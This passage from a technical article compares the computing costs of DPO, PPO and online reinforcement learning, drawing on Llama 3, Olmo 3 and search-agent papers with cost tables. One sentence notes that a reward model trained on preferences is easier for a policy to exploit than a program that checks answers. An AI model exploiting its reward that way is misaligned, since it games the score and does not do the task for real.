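| Semi-online DPO, DPO in rounds | Also most of the waiting for long answers | Keep generation and judging; train on older answers |
| ReaL | Idle GPUs and data exchange that a fixed layout causes | Keeps all four models and all the arithmetic; adds transfers of weights |
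| OPPO | Waiting for the longest answers and part of the scoring time | Keeps all four models and all the arithmetic; delays some answers by an iteration |
| RLHFSpec | Many of the successive passes through the policy | Keeps all four models and the updates; adds a drafter |
| Asynchronous training | Waiting between generation and updates | Keeps all the arithmetic; adds a copy of the policy and trains on older answers |

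## Which methods do developers use now?

Recent published recipes tend to combine offline and online methods. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, citing its lower computing needs as one reason for choosing it over PPO. In 2025, Ai2 trained its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model with DPO and then with online reinforcement learning, which took about a hundred times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run. Online training can still be too expensive for small groups, especially when the model has to use paid services in every rollout.

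### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

Meta already had experience with PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) describes using both PPO and rejection sampling to train chat models of up to 70 billion parameters on human preferences. Rejection sampling, like RAFT, fine-tunes the model on the best of several answers. Early versions of the chat model used rejection sampling alone, and later versions added PPO after it.

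The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing for large models and gave better results, particularly on tests of following precise instructions. The paper's introduction adds that reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. A team member quoted in the Interconnects newsletter article *frontier model post training* said the simple procedure was also more practical, because it was reproducible and people working on coding or mathematics could prepare data separately and feed it all into the same loop.

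Computing was therefore an explicit reason, though not the only one. Meta's account gives no figures for the comparison with PPO, so one can't tell how much computing DPO saved or how carefully the team tuned PPO. The claim that DPO needed less computing is plausible. By the earlier byte count, PPO with four models of 405 billion parameters needs 14.6 TB for model data, which would fill 183 GPUs of 80 GB before activations. DPO needs 7.3 TB, which would fill 92. A smaller critic and reward model would narrow the gap. The claim that DPO performed better is harder to assess, because PPO's results depend so much on its settings.

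### What Llama 3 kept from PPO

Choosing DPO didn't free Meta from generating text or training a reward model. The team repeated the following steps in six rounds:

1. Recent models wrote two answers to each prompt, and people compared them.
2. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one for SFT.
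4. DPO trained the resulting model, mainly on the newest comparisons.

This is close to running DPO in rounds, with people judging the answers. Unlike PPO, it doesn't need a critic or new answers between updates. The models that write the answers stay fixed during each round, so the GPUs can generate in bulk. Meta also used PagedAttention, which allocates KV cache memory as answers grow. Meta's changes to generation more than doubled throughput.

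The two answers in a pair came from different models, so they weren't strictly the policy's own. But the team used the newest comparisons because their answers were closer to what the current policy would write. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which slightly outdated answers worked well but answers far from the policy's own did not.

The team also changed the DPO loss in two ways. It added an SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that answer from becoming less probable, the danger Lambert warns of. And it left formatting tokens out of the loss, because including them sometimes made the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Both answers in a pair end with the same marker, so DPO pushes that token's probability up in one answer and down in the other. Neither change needs another pass through the model.

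Llama 3 can read up to 128,000 tokens, but Meta used only short texts for DPO. The company saw no loss of long-context ability as long as the SFT model was already good at long texts. The team suspects that DPO makes too few updates to harm this ability. Using short texts also reduces activation memory.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Ai2 trained three families of open models (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The last stage for OLMo 2 used PPO at first. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the later 32-billion-parameter version switched to GRPO and so no longer needed a reward model. Since a program already scored the answers, the reward model had probably been used only to initialize PPO's critic.

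*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines of models: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Many of the preference pairs follow a method called delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, so both answers can come from models other than the one being trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter versions used about 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. The Instruct set reuses the Think prompt pool with reasoning switched off, and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

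| | Llama 3 405B | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | Rejection sampling and SFT, then DPO; six rounds | SFT, DPO, online RL | SFT starting from Think's SFT model, DPO, online RL |
| Source of the pairs | Recent Llama models; people compared the answers | Stronger and weaker models | The same method, plus GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs |
| Stated purpose of DPO | Less computing than PPO, better results, simpler and more stable training | Gains beyond SFT; preparation for RL | Better conversation and shorter answers |
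| Computing for DPO | Undisclosed in the account of the recipe | 32B: about 18 hours for a sweep, 64 GPUs per run | 7B: about 40 GPU-hours in an outside experiment |
| Computing for online RL | No online RL stage | 32B: about 5 days, then 21 days on 224 GPUs | Undisclosed in the cost breakdown |

The 40 GPU-hours come from *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on giving some tokens more weight than others in preference training. Its experiments updated all 7 billion parameters in one pass over 209,000 of the Instruct pairs. If every text had filled the limit of 2,048 tokens, the $8N$ rule would give 27 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 at half its rated peak, so the measured time is plausible. At $2 per GPU-hour, which Ettinger and colleagues assume for the slightly older H100, the run would cost $80. Computing the token weights beforehand took another 63 GPU-hours.

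### What Olmo 3's stages cost

Ettinger and colleagues published how long each stage of training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took and how many GPUs most stages used. Multiplying the two gives approximate GPU-hours for those stages.

| Stage | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 512 or 1,024 GPUs, 47 days | 1,038,000 | $2.08 million |
| SFT, four learning rates | 4 × 256 GPUs, 36 hours | 36,900 | $74,000 |
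| DPO, one run | 64 GPUs, up to 18 hours | up to 1,150 | up to $2,300 |
| Extended reinforcement learning | 224 GPUs, 21 days | 112,900 | $226,000 |

The last line covers only the extension that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. The first version had already had about five days of reinforcement learning, but the cost breakdown doesn't list how many GPUs that took. The team also tried several learning rates in the DPO stage, but even ten full DPO runs would have used about a tenth of the extension's GPU-hours.

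The extension took 11% as many GPU-hours as training the base model. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage took 1.6% as much arithmetic as pretraining, and most of that probably went to processing the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since GPU-hours include time that the GPUs spend waiting, but online training clearly took a much larger share of the computing in this case than it did for InstructGPT.

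Cost alone doesn't explain why Ai2 used DPO in Olmo 3, since a team trying to avoid the expense of online training wouldn't follow DPO with three weeks of it. Ai2 also had people who knew how to run reinforcement learning. The model's main contributors include Noukhovitch, who led the work on *Asynchronous RLHF*, and Lambert.

Ettinger and colleagues give a different reason. They report that DPO on contrasting pairs taught the Think model things that SFT alone had not, and made the reinforcement learning that followed more effective. Scores improved at each stage. Offline data can do this because they may contain answers that the policy would almost never write. Zhao and colleagues write in their survey of post-training that learning from outside text can introduce new behaviour, while learning from a model's own answers corrects its behaviour in the situations it actually reaches. If a model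 never solves a problem, GRPO gives all its attempts the same reward and learns nothing from them, so an earlier stage that brings the success rate above zero makes the later rollouts worth the computation.

That reasoning explains why some offline training should come first, but not why it has to be DPO, since more SFT on the stronger model's answers would also introduce new behaviour. The case for DPO rests on Ai2's finding that the model learned more from the contrast between two answers than from the better answer alone. In earlier experiments, by contrast, models trained with DPO and IPO learned little from answers unlike their own. Those experiments used older models and different pairs, so the results don't contradict Ai2's, but delta learning may not work as well elsewhere.

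Developers can also skip the earlier stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ai2 did this for a research series called RL-Zero, with about 105,000 prompts for each subject, mainly to study how pretraining data affect the outcome. It kept all three stages for its flagship models.

### Do reasoning runs make online preference training cheaper?

Besta and colleagues say that reinforcement learning uses more computing than any other form of post-training for reasoning models. They cite OpenAI's statement that it used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning in developing its o3 model as it had before. Much of this training uses mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. A developer that runs such training already has a system for generating answers during training, and could use the same system to train on human preferences.

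Developers use largely the same software for RLHF and for reasoning training. OpenRLHF began as a tool for RLHF and is now used for both. RLHFuse speeds up the same sequence of generation, scoring and updates for both. Ai2 reports that improvements to its system made reinforcement learning four times as fast, and an online preference run could benefit from most of them.

Online DPO's extra computing would also be small compared with the reasoning run. In the earlier budget for a 7-billion-parameter model, online DPO took 9.2 more GPU-hours than offline DPO for every 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 200,000 pairs of answers, the difference would be about 170 A100 GPU-hours, or 0.15% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's extension. If the answers were twenty times as long, as reasoning answers can be, the difference would be around 3%, or somewhat more because long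 answers need larger KV caches.

Scoring takes more computing for preferences than for mathematics. A program can check a mathematical answer by comparing two numbers, which uses almost no computing. By the earlier count, GRPO takes $12N$ FLOPs per token when a program checks the answers and $14N$ with a reward model as large as the policy, an increase of 17%. Besta and colleagues note that the difference grows when a reward model has to judge each step of the reasoning separately. A very large judge would use even more computing.

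Olmo 3 is some evidence that developers use this. OLMo 2 applied reinforcement learning only to a narrower set of checkable tasks, while Olmo 3 also applies it to code and general conversation. No program can decide whether a conversational answer is good, so this part of the run needs a different way to score answers. Once Ai2 had a system for online training, it extended that system to tasks that earlier RLHF would have handled separately.

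The prediction fails in another respect, because Ai2 kept the offline stage too. A DPO run costs at most about 1% as much as the extension, so dropping DPO would save almost nothing. DPO's low cost, which used to be an argument for using it instead of reinforcement learning, is a reason for a developer that pays for both to keep it.

For Llama 3, Meta was already generating 10 to 30 answers per prompt in 2024, but it still preferred DPO to PPO. Its system generated answers in bulk from a fixed model, which is much simpler than sending new weights to the generator after every few updates. The argument about shared costs applies only when a developer has built a system that can update the generator this often.

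The benefit of longer training also depends on how reliable the scores are. Ai2 could gain from 21 more days of training partly because the policy can't easily get a wrong answer past a program that checks mathematical answers. A reward model trained on preferences is easier to exploit, and in AlpacaFarm the quality of the answers peaked early, so a longer PPO run would not have been useful even if rollouts had taken less compute.

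Memory still influences which online method developers choose. Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning systems often use GRPO and similar methods, largely because they don't need memory for a critic, which also makes large runs simpler. However, VAPO, a recent reasoning system, went back to PPO, which does use a critic. PPO's memory use is therefore still a drawback, but now mainly because of the critic and much less because of sampling.

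### When rollouts have to search the web

Some new tasks make online training more expensive than it was for chat. For example, a research agent answers difficult questions by repeatedly searching the web and reading pages. Each rollout during online training requires many calls to paid search services, and the GPUs may have to wait for the replies.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. If they used eight GPUs rented at $2 an hour each, the GPUs cost $5.30 to $8 per update, so the $7 in search fees roughly doubled the total. The bursts of search requests also risked exceeding the services' limits. Zhou and colleagues estimate that two other groups spent more than $2,900 on searches to train WebExplorer and more than $4,300 to train DeepDive.

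They trained OffSeeker offline instead, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. SFT used 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger, proprietary models. The resulting model then attempted each task in a new set several times, and another language model scored the attempts. For each task, the team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept the pairs with a clear difference in score. They then used DPO to train the model on the resulting 21,000 pairs. The same model had generated these pairs, which should help DPO, and because the dataset was fixed, the model made no searches during training.

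The table gives the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly on six tests. GAIA covers general assistant tasks, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) covers expert knowledge, and the others mainly test web search. WebSailor-v2 and Tongyi DeepResearch are larger agents trained with online reinforcement learning, and a separate row gives WebSailor-v2's scores before that training.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
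|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer 8B, online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, online RL | 70.9 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 32.9 | – | 72.2 |

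OffSeeker and WebExplorer are the same size. Each leads on three tests, and their averages are almost equal, at 35.9 and 36.2. OffSeeker's strong results are mostly due to SFT, which alone reached an average of 33.7, and DPO added 2.2 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because the two agents learned from different SFT data and Zhou and colleagues ran the WebExplorer tests themselves.

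The paper's claim that OffSeeker competes with 30-billion-parameter agents trained online holds only for some of them. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, OffSeeker scores 26.6 and the first WebSailor, which has 32 billion parameters, scores 25.5. But OffSeeker scores far below WebSailor-v2 and Tongyi DeepResearch on every test where it can be compared with them. Reinforcement learning explains only part of that gap, because WebSailor-v2 was already ahead of OffSeeker after supervised fine-tuning.

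Online training can add a lot, but a large gain isn't guaranteed. It raised WebSailor-v2's average over the four tests by 10.4 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.7 on the same tests. DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, improved by only about one point on average over three tests after its online stage.

OffSeeker's search fees are also higher than the zero listed in the paper's cost comparison, which leaves out the searches needed to create the training data. Each set of four preference pairs came from two good and two bad attempts, so the pairs required at least 21,000 attempts, on top of the 33,000 records for SFT. In a sample of the team's tasks, the average solution used 11.2 tool calls. At that rate, the data took about 600,000 calls, though some of these ran code or used other tools that may have been free.

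Reusing the data saves computation, as it did with preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues released their dataset, so another group can train on it without running any searches, and repeat the training with different settings.

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) faced a similar cost when training models to negotiate. Each online update would have required new conversations with a commercial model playing the other party, then paid judging by another model. They instead recorded 8,000 negotiations for each of four settings and reused them throughout training. They trained on these conversations with PPO's clipped loss rather than DPO, using a judge's score for each turn as the advantage.

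How much these fees matter depends on the developer's budget. DeepDive's searches cost $4,300, which is 2% of the estimated price of Olmo 3's extended reinforcement learning. A developer that can afford a run of that size could easily cover the searches, but an academic group could use the same money for more than fifty runs of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, at the $80 each that the *GAW-PO* run would cost.
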